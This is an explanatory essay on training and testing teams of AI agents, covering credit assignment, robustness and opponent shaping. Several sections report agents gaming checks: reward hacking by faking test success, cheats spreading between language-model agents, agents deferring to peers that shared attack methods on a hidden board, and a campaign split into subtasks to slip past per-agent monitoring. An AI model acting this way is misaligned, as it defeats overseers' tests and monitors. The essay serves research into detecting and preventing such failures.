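Under a shared reward, an agent can do almost nothing and still receive full credit for its teammates' work. Researchers call such an agent lazy. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a lazy agent in a pair of language-model agents that solved mathematics problems. One agent planned and monitored the work while the other did the calculations. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its steps from the model and recorded how much the probabilities for the next step changed.

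During training with an existing method, ReMA, the influence of the agent that did the calculations rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. It often left its replies blank or repeated what the planner had written. The pair scored 75.0% on a standard test before training and 74.4% after it, so the score alone would not have shown that one agent had stopped contributing.

The cause was ReMA's training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by the number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both succeed, each turn in the shorter one counts about twice as much, so training favours replies that end the conversation sooner. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the division, gave credit to replies that influenced what came next, and rewarded the calculating agent for starting afresh when its earlier work was misleading it. The pair's average score over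 seven tests rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single model trained alone averaged 55.1%, which was better than the pair with the lazy agent. Influence is only a rough guide to usefulness, however, because a misleading reply also changes what comes next.

A tester can look for lazy agents by replacing each agent in turn with a default policy and running the team again. If the score barely changes, the agent is either lazy or a spare. Disabling its teammates as well would show which, because only a spare would take over their work.

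### How developers train teams of language models

The simplest way to avoid the credit problem is to train only one member of the team. Schmid's *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* explains that Moonshot trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 but froze its subagents and left their work out of the training objective. Because the subagents are frozen, they cannot adapt to the orchestrator.

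Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared this approach with two ways of training everyone. Their main agent answers hard research questions by sending out subagents, which search the web separately and write reports. The team attempts each question four times, and each attempt receives an advantage A, which is positive if it did better than the average of the four. With shared credit, every subagent inherits A. In their own method, LEAD-RL, a judge model first labels each report, and the subagent receives

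$$\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{if the report was helpful,}\\ A & \text{if it was neutral,}\\ \min(A,0) & \text{if it was harmful,}\end{cases}$$

scaled down when there are many subagents. A useful report therefore loses nothing when the team fails, and a misleading one gains nothing when the team succeeds in spite of it.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
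| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| All agents, credit by report | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Shared credit made the reports clearly worse but lowered the share of correct answers by only 1.5 percentage points. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because the helpful and harmful rates rely on the same kind of judgement that the agents trained on. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce what the judge rates highly. The share of correct answers was one percentage point higher than the starting model's, which could be chance.

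Rewarding agents for their contributions also gives them something new to exploit. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that this may encourage agents to claim credit falsely or to hide their work so that others cannot claim it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists similar problems with other rewards. Agents pad their messages when a judge scores each one, and make needless tool calls when successful calls are rewarded. The survey adds that most academic methods train on runs of about 100 steps or fewer, whereas Kimi K2.5's teams run for up to 1,500. Published results may therefore overstate how well credit assignment works in deployed teams.

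### Loopholes divided among the team

Credit assignment assumes that the team reward measures what the designer wants. Often it does not, and the agents then learn to exploit the difference, which is known as reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour from the researchers involved, many of them about such loopholes.

A team of agents can exploit a flaw in their shared reward even when no single agent's behavior looks wrong. For example, the traffic signals in a district might share a reward that penalizes only the queues detected by road sensors. If each signal on the edge of the district shortens its inbound green phase by three seconds, queues build up outside the district on roads without sensors, and the reward improves. An engineer who inspected any one signal would see only a slightly short green phase, and would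 have to measure the total traffic held outside the district to find the fault.

Documented cases come close to this but do not match it exactly. One is pseudo-parallelism, in which an orchestrator that earns a bonus for working in parallel starts subagents that do no useful work, though each may complete its small task properly. The finishing bonus in the reward for Moonshot's orchestrator guards against this, and Moonshot reduced both bonuses to zero during training. The number of active subagents is also a poor measure of time saved. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

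When agents have separate roles, one can plan a cheat that another carries out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with tests that a program could fool, for example by exiting early with a signal that means success. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they describe using these models as planners for coders that had not learned to cheat. When the planner could revise its plans, Llama 3.3 70B as the coder produced a confirmed cheat on 41% of the problems, compared with none under a clean planner. The coder was following a plan from a model that submitted no code itself. Several orchestrators that did not cheat also gave more work to a cheating coder than to a clean version of the same model. They chose coders partly by their record of passing tests.

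Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. The attackers designed this division and the agents did not learn it from a reward, but it got past monitoring that looked at each agent separately.

### Correlated failure

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts, assuming that the copies will rarely fail together. That assumption is weaker for agents with the same weights. Suppose a checker misses 5% of faults. Three checkers that fail independently would all miss about one fault in 8,000. If a fifth of each checker's misses come from a weakness that all three share, they would all miss about one in 100. Three copies of a deterministic network with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so they would all miss one in 20, the same as a single copy.

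Agents can fail together without communicating. Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour that starts in a shared environment, such as a code repository where a single misleading file could affect many agents at once. Anderson therefore recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family. According to the orchestration survey, a checker from the same family that is trained alongside the agents can drift with them until its approval carries no information.

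Two copies of a model can still behave differently if their tasks differ. In one experiment described below, a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents that cheated. Duplication is therefore least useful where agents see the same things and do the same job, which is also where parameter sharing is most natural.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made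 the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

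Agents in that experiment saw whatever their teammates produced, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Planting cheats in the record gave a cleaner comparison. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the most-tested model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. The starting rates vary a good deal with the model and the wording of the task, but the increase is large in both models.

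Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record, and a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. The label removed the approval, but agents could still see a method that worked. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but has not tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

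The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with nothing marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

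These experiments made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest program could pass. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues examined how much this matters by passing code along a chain of agents. If each agent sees k passing programs from the one before, they show that a small share of cheats is multiplied at each step by about

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where θ₁ is the chance that an agent copies a cheat when one of the k examples contains it, and u₀ is its success rate when none does. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, cheating dies out if agents solve 80% of the tasks (ℛ = 0.63) and grows if they solve 30% (ℛ = 1.67). The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example, which was not true of Vaid's teams. It does explain why hard tasks are the riskiest, since they leave few honest programs to dilute the cheats.

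### From language models to other trained teams

Vaid's agents had fixed weights and learned the cheat by reading a teammate's code. A traffic signal that receives only queue lengths and signal phases has nothing comparable to read, so the percentages do not apply to it. An exploit can still spread without imitation among signals that share parameters, because when one agent finds it by chance during training, it changes the network that all the agents use. Lazy agents and the trap in the climbing game can also occur without language, because both arise from how a shared reward trains separate policies.

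Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues link the training of language-model agents to the later spread of cheating between them. Their cheating agents were trained on documents about the testing software and then by reinforcement learning. Agents that had been through only one of these stages passed on almost nothing. Training may also make agents more receptive to their peers. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents was an important reason why the agents that attacked Hugging Face deferred to one another. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and shared attack methods on a hidden message board. In its reasoning, one agent justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that subagent training may teach a general habit of complying with peers and copying them. The evidence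 for this effect comes from one incident, in which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals.

Models differ so much in how readily they copy another agent's cheating that developers need to test their own team with a planted cheat. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found nearly the reverse with other versions. After seeing five programs from a cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. The test should also let agents retry after a failure. With ten examples, GPT-5.5 still almost never copied the cheating at first, but after seeing the error messages it cheated on 25% of the tasks it had failed.

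## Disturbances, hostile teammates and the gap between simulator and world

Even with familiar partners and a sound reward, a team can fail because a camera gets dirty, a motor responds late, or an intruder takes control of one robot. An operator needs to know how well the team performs during these problems and how well it recovers afterwards. Li and colleagues give a formula for each, and note that research on cooperative learning often treats the two as the same.

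### Robustness and resilience

Let u be a disturbance, such as a pattern of sensor noise, drawn from a stated range of disturbances 𝒰 called the uncertainty set. Robustness is the reward that the joint policy π can expect while the disturbance lasts:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0\Big].$$

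Resilience is the reward it can expect once the disturbance has stopped, starting at time t_u from the state s_u in which the disturbance left the system:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_{t_u}=s_u\Big].$$

Here ρ₀ is the usual distribution of starting states and ρ_u is the distribution of states after a disturbance. In a power grid, robustness is how much of the supply survives a short circuit, and resilience is how well supply returns after engineers clear the fault.

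A team can have either property without the other, as Li and colleagues show with pairs of simulated quadrotor drones. In one task each drone flies to its own target. When both drones received slightly false observations, calculated to mislead them, they reached roughly the right area but kept drifting off their targets. After the false readings stopped, they flew to their targets without trouble, so the pair was resilient but not robust. In another task two drones share a target among obstacles. They still reached it, with minor collisions, when the obstacles were larger and more numerous. But when they started close to the target with the obstacles back to normal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and the pair never settled. That pair was robust but not resilient, probably because it had always practised from further away. (The paper's appendix prints the headings of these two cases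 the wrong way round.)

The resilience formula adds up reward, so it can hide whether and how a team recovers. Suppose a team normally earns 10 points per step. After a fault, one team earns nothing for 20 steps and then returns to 10, while another earns 8 per step from then on. Over the 100 steps after the fault, ignoring the discount, both score 800. The second team never fully recovers, so an operator would want to see the whole recovery curve.

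### A test of 18 tasks under 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues measured robustness and resilience in 82,620 experiments. Six of their 18 tasks involve pairs of robot hands, six involve quadrotors, three involve traffic, and three involve voltage control with 6 to 38 solar inverters. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for agents with different roles. They produced 34 versions by changing one training setting at a time, and trained each version from five random starts. They then gave each trained team one test without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience.

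Six of the 13 disturbances corrupt what agents observe. They add random noise, errors calculated to change the agent's next action as much as possible, or errors chosen by an attacker that has learned to do lasting damage. Each type has a weak form that affects every agent and a strong form that affects one. Another six corrupt the agents' actions in the same pattern. The last varies the environment, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and uses the worst result from 50 draws. Some of these settings change how the task is scored, such as the penalty for a collision, so part of any drop in score under this disturbance may come from the scoring itself.

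Under mild disturbances, the teams that did best in ordinary conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. A high score in ordinary simulation is therefore some evidence that a team will cope with slight sensor noise, but much weaker evidence that it will cope with a serious fault.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. Results correlated much less across observation, action and environment disturbances than within each kind. Li and colleagues call the kinds "uncorrelated", although their statistical test shows only that the correlations are lower. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, plausibly because it adds noise to actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute the robustness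 to disturbed observations to the centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too, so that explanation is incomplete.

Teams that withstood a small disturbance to every member often failed under a large disturbance to one. For example, suppose the two robots at the narrow aisle follow the rule that the robot on the left goes first. If a fault swaps left and right for both robots, they exchange roles and still score 1. If it affects only one of them, either both wait and score 0, or both go and score −10. A test that only disturbed both robots together would not reveal this problem.

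Parameter sharing lowered ordinary performance, robustness and resilience on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared network learns less about each agent's role and is more exposed when other agents are disturbed. Sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. In further tests without disturbances, sharing raised the score from 11.6 to 18.6 in a small StarCraft battle, but lowered it from 17,261 to 12,256 for a simulated ant whose joints are divided among four agents.

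In nine of the 18 tasks, changing one training setting had more effect than changing the algorithm. A robustness result for one MAPPO team is therefore weak evidence about a MAPPO team trained with other settings. Robustness also kept changing after the ordinary score had levelled off. Saving the version with the best combined score, instead of the last one, raised robustness by 13.6% on average and ordinary performance by 2.9%. The same disturbances appear to have been used both to choose the version and to grade it. If so, part of that gain is automatic, and a developer who copies the method should reserve some disturbances for the final test.

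The four environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world" are all simulators. Two imitate existing robots and two draw on traffic or power-grid data. Li and colleagues left out the one traffic task built on an actual city's road network, Monaco, because its junctions differ too much from one another. The results show how disturbances interact with training, but they would need checking on hardware before anyone used them to predict failure rates.

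### Attacks through a single agent

An attacker looks for a team's weakest point, which random faults rarely hit. In 2020 Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues studied attacks on a cooperative team through one member's observations. The attacker slightly alters the input to that agent's neural network, but not the network itself, so that the agent picks an action that hurts the team. The other agents still receive correct observations, but their teammate now behaves in ways they never encountered in training.

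An attacker who cannot tamper with any sensor may still be able to place an agent in the environment. Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019, in two-player competitive games, that such an agent can learn an adversarial policy, which is behaviour that makes its opponent act badly. The attack works through the opponent's normal observations, so checking the sensors for tampering would not reveal it.

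A Byzantine teammate is one that may behave in any way, because it is faulty or because someone has taken it over. The term comes from distributed computing. One defence, published in 2023, trains agents to act without knowing whether each teammate is sound. Li and colleagues report that the resulting policies withstood disturbed actions but remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. An earlier method, M3DDPG, trained agents against small disturbances to every agent and failed when a single agent was strongly disturbed.

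Recent attacks need less information, so keeping the policy secret is weak protection. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) describes an attacker that has no access to the team's networks and trains imitations of the agents from their observed behaviour. The attacker then works out which agent matters most at the moment, chooses a harmful action for it, and alters its observations so that it takes that action. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that doesn't need the imitations and adds small errors that make teammates see the same situation differently. In several of the 22 tasks tested, this did at least as much damage as attacks that first learn to imitate the team.

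Defences work best against the attacks they were designed for. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining the victims of its attack in the video game StarCraft II, with the attackers present, did not protect them well. It describes PATROL, a game-theoretic defence, as effective when there is one attacker and one victim with opposite goals and the defender knows about the attacker beforehand. A team in an open environment can seldom count on having that knowledge.

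Teams of language models face the same problem in the messages they exchange. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026), malicious members cut the team's task success to 30.3% when they coordinated their attacks, compared with 35.7% when they acted independently, and the attack success rate rose from 61.4% to 67.2%. The paper's defence, which corrects messages sentence by sentence, improved task success by an average of 37% and reduced successful attacks by 45% compared with no defence, though many attacks still succeeded.

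Developers can test a team by attacking each member in turn, using an attacker trained against the exact version they plan to release. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker, with this much training and access, did not find one.

### Four gaps between the simulator and the world

Disturbances and attacks can be rehearsed in a simulator, but the simulator itself differs from the world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the simulator gap of a policy as

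$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi),$$

where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same performance measure taken in the simulator and in the real system. They trace it to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Their definitions describe a single agent, and each difference can grow in a team.

The observation gap arises because real readings are noisy, late or missing. In a team, messages between agents can also get lost. In the three-by-three grid of *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, every junction observes the signals at its neighbours, which takes 24 transmissions per step. If each fails independently 1% of the time, at least one fails in about 21% of steps. Engineers then have to fill in the missing value. A zero may look like a genuine reading, and the last known value gets older at every step. A junction that acts on an old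 reading may release a line of cars towards a red light, and its neighbour then faces a queue that the simulator never produced.

For language-model agents, the observation gap includes users writing in another language. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. The models often chose the right tool but filled in values in the user's language, which the tool could not accept. In a team, the next agent may receive the failed result without the original request, which would leave it unable to identify the cause.

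The action gap covers commands that take effect late, weakly or not at all. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, describe an action gap that exists only in teams. Their wheeled robots carry blocks and folding ramps to build structures. In the training simulator, all robots finish each action at the same moment. A real robot might take a second to move one block's length from a standstill and less if it is already moving. Turning takes longer. As a result, some robots are still finishing one action when others have begun the next.

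Zhao and colleagues reproduced this timing in a second, slower simulator. A team that built the target structure in 96.9% of attempts in the training simulator succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts in the second one. Each robot could still perform every individual action, but the team had learned sequences that relied on all the robots moving in step.

The transition gap is a difference between simulator and world in what happens next after the same state and actions. For each agent in a team, what happens next depends on its partners, so even a simulator with perfect physics has a transition gap if real partners respond differently from simulated ones. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small error can cascade. The error makes one agent deviate, its peers adjust, and their adjustments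 change the first agent's situation again. The paper mainly concerns agents that are still learning, but frozen policies can form the same loop, because each agent's actions depend on what it observes of the others.

The reward gap arises when the simulated reward leaves out something that matters in use, such as the time and money a language-model agent spends on tools. Late or failed actions can also change the reward the agent earns in deployment. If a team keeps learning after deployment and its reward is the sum of local measurements, one broken queue detector distorts the learning signal for every junction. A frozen policy still behaves as the incomplete simulated reward trained it to, and its simulator score doesn't show that anything was left out.

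These categories help engineers decide what to vary in a test. They do not cover ordinary software faults in the equipment around the policy, such as the bugs engineers found during a 100-car highway test.

### Domain randomisation

A common remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators. The developer first chooses the properties to vary, written ξ, and a distribution p over their values. At the start of each training run, the program draws new values, and the agents train as usual. Over many runs this maximises

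$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big],$$

the average reward across the drawn simulators. This is the same kind of average as the robustness formula, so domain randomisation trains directly for robustness over the chosen range. It presupposes that the real system lies within that range. Rare conditions also count for little, because an average gives each condition only as much weight as its probability.

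The number of possible combinations of agents' properties grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of four robots may be slow or normal, there are 16 cases, and a program that only slows all four together covers two of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers must also randomise how the agents' properties relate to one another.

Zhao and colleagues tried domain randomisation on their building task by replacing each action with "stop" 30% of the time. Success in the second simulator rose only from 14 to 15 of 30 attempts, which could easily be chance. The randomised fault may have been the wrong one, because a stopped robot skips its move, whereas a late robot completes its move and then continues.

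Zhao and colleagues did better by changing where training starts. They ran the team in the second simulator, recorded the situations it got into, and used some of these as starting points for more training in the first. This raised success to 20 of 30, and to 23 of 30 when combined with randomised stops. The method trains resilience, because the agents practise continuing from states that a disturbance has produced. Training from unfamiliar positions similarly helped separately trained agents cook together in Overcooked. The evidence is limited, though, because the simulator that supplied the starting points was also used for the test. Zhao and colleagues showed their robots building and competing in the real arena, but they measured these success rates only in simulation.

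### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust training replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi;P).$$

Here P is a model of how the environment changes from step to step, and the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every model that the developer wants to guard against. Farhat and colleagues build the set around a best-guess model P*. For each state s and joint action **a**, it contains all the models within a distance ρ:

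$$\mathcal{P}(s,\mathbf{a})=\{P : D(P,\,P^*(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf{a}))\le\rho\}.$$

One of the distance measures is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Suppose the best guess is that a robot's grip succeeds 90% of the time. With ρ = 0.1, the success rate is 80% under the worst model in the set. For a task that needs ten successful grips in a row, the chance of finishing falls from 35% to 11%.

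To find a robust policy, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It values each joint action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows under the worst permitted model. Farhat and colleagues' version also learns P* as it goes by counting what happened after each action, and adds a bonus for actions the agents have rarely tried.

The method guarantees that, if the real environment lies in the set, the team will do no worse than the worst-case value the algorithm calculated for its policy. However, the developer cannot determine from a simulator alone how large ρ must be for the set to include the real world. The formulation also assumes that every agent sees the full state, which agents in a Dec-POMDP do not. The policies it finds are equilibria, meaning that no agent could improve its own worst case by changing alone, but a better joint policy may still exist. In the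 climbing game, for example, a team can be in equilibrium with a reward of 7 when 11 is available.

Farhat and colleagues also prove a limit on learning this way in the field. If the worst case involves states that never occur in normal operation, then on some problems every algorithm keeps making serious mistakes at the same rate, however long it runs. Agents cannot learn from experience how to handle a flood if none occurs while they are learning. Even without this difficulty, the unavoidable loss during learning grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. For nine signals with eight phases each, that square root is about 11,600.

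Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, use a simpler uncertainty set for traffic. It consists of 11 demand patterns, such as heavy flow from north to south, and all mixtures of them. A second learning program acts as the adversary. Every ten simulated minutes, it receives the average speed and density at each junction and chooses the mixture for the next ten minutes. Its reward is the total time that vehicles spend waiting. The signal controllers train against these mixtures, and the adversary adapts as they improve.

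They tested four kinds of controller on a simulated network of 30 junctions in Monaco. The table shows the number of queued vehicles before and after this retraining, first as an average over the demand patterns and then for the worst pattern.

| Controller | Average queue | Worst queue |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic agents | 55 → 16 | 203 → 55 |
| Actor-critic agents that see their neighbours' recent policies | 19 → 14 | 49 → 47 |
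| Independent value-based agents | 124 → 26 | 315 → 81 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 64 → 16 | 215 → 55 |

All four controllers also did better on a twelfth pattern that was absent from training. But the Monaco patterns all have the same total demand, about 2,383 vehicles an hour, so mixing them changes where the cars are going but not how many there are. A city could not rely on these results for a surge in traffic, such as after a stadium event. The set also omits accidents and road closures, which Pei and colleagues leave to future work.

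In the group's earlier experiment on nine junctions, the robust controller cut the worst average queue from 105 to 51 vehicles. The ordinary controller had trained on a single, even pattern of demand, whereas the robust one also trained on eight of the nine test patterns. The greater variety of training patterns alone might therefore explain much of the improvement. The ordinary controller's queues were longest under the only pattern taken from recorded traffic, in central Athens, which is a reason to include field data in the uncertainty set.

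### The cost to ordinary performance

Preparing a system for the worst case can in principle make it perform worse in normal conditions, as engineers often object. Suppose policy A scores 100 in normal conditions and 20 in a flood, while policy B scores 80 in both. Worst-case training selects B. If it floods 5% of the time, A averages 96, 16 points more than B. B has the better average only if it floods more than a quarter of the time.

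Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that average queues also became shorter. The ordinary controllers had trained on all 11 patterns in equal shares, so the improvement shows that they had fallen well short of the best possible average. They had also trained for less time. The robust versions started from the finished ordinary ones and trained for 1,000 more episodes. At one decision every five seconds, that added about 1.3 million steps to the original million. Pei and colleagues have not yet tested whether longer ordinary training would do as well.

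The objection is therefore weak against policies that have not reached their best performance, which probably include many deployed ones. It becomes stronger as ordinary training improves or the uncertainty set grows. Zhao and colleagues warn that too much randomisation can make agents so cautious that they fail at the original task. In their training simulator, randomised stops lowered success from 96.9% to 90.0%, although results varied between runs and the loss disappeared when they added the new starting points.

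A developer can measure the trade-off by training for the same length of time with several sizes of uncertainty set and reporting average and worst-case performance for each. The acceptable loss of ordinary performance depends on how bad the worst case is. Preventing a collision between robots and people could justify a large loss, while avoiding a few extra minutes of queueing might not justify any. Designers can also keep a policy trained for ordinary conditions and place fixed limits on its actions, such as barrier functions, which researchers have tried on vehicle hardware.

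## Exploitation and collusion among learners with different owners

Agents with different owners raise two further problems, because each trains on its own reward and may still be learning while the others are. One agent can steer another's learning to its own advantage. This cannot happen in a team with a single reward, where no member gains at another's expense. Agents can also learn to cooperate in ways that leave people outside the group worse off.

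### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually study these problems in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

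Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players defect, they get −2 each, although they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Repeating the game changes the incentives because players can respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. With a discount factor of 0.96, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns −1.92 per round, while constant cooperation earns −1.

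Independent learners tend to defect even in the repeated game. Each follows the gradient of its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Early in training the partner's moves are nearly random, so cooperating lowers an agent's reward by a point per round and brings little in return. Both agents learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. In 50 runs, pairs of these "naive" learners averaged −1.98.

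### Anticipating the partner's next update

LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, takes the partner's learning into account. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two policies, and V¹ and V² the two agents' expected discounted rewards. Agent 1 assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step,

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

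and tries to maximise its reward after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). It also differentiates through the step, which means working out how a change in its own policy would alter what the partner learns. For small steps this gives the update

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2,$$

where δ and η are step sizes. A naive learner uses only the first two terms. In the last term, ∇V¹ with respect to θ² measures how agent 1 would benefit from changes in the partner's policy, and the second derivative of V² measures how agent 1 can influence the direction of those changes.

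This can produce tit-for-tat. If agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, its partner's gradient begins to favour cooperation. Agent 1 benefits when its partner cooperates more, so the last term pushes it towards reciprocating. When both agents used LOLA, they played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06.

These agents had exact access to each other's parameters, which a competitor would rarely provide. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the partner's policy from its behaviour. In their Coin Game, an agent earns a point for collecting any coin, but its partner loses two points if the coin was the partner's colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate those parameters.

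### From reciprocity to extortion

LOLA's extra term leads the agent to influence its partner in whatever way raises the agent's own reward, whether or not the partner gains. When paired with a naive learner, LOLA averaged a reward of −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but LOLA gained more.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended this influence over a much longer period. Its method, M-FOS, treats each game as one move in a larger game. After each game, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS selects its own policy for the next one. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total reward over 100 updates, so it can accept a loss now to change what the partner learns later. It doesn't need the partner's learning rule, although in the prisoner's dilemma it does receive the partner's current policy.

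M-FOS first played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep the learner returning to it. The table shows the average score per round for the method in each row against the partner in each column.

| | Naive partner | LOLA partner | M-FOS partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
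| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Yet two M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that the same method commonly learns to exploit when trained against naive learners and to reciprocate when trained against itself.

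The result against LOLA depended on how Lu and colleagues searched for a policy. A genetic algorithm, which mutates many candidate policies and keeps the best, found the policy that scored −0.73. With proximal policy optimisation, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. Foerster and colleagues had earlier tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that anticipated LOLA's learning step, and found no gain. They warned that a global search might still succeed.

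A fixed strategy can exploit a learner too, as Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Player X can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the long-run average scores satisfy

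$$s_X-1=\chi\,(s_Y-1),$$

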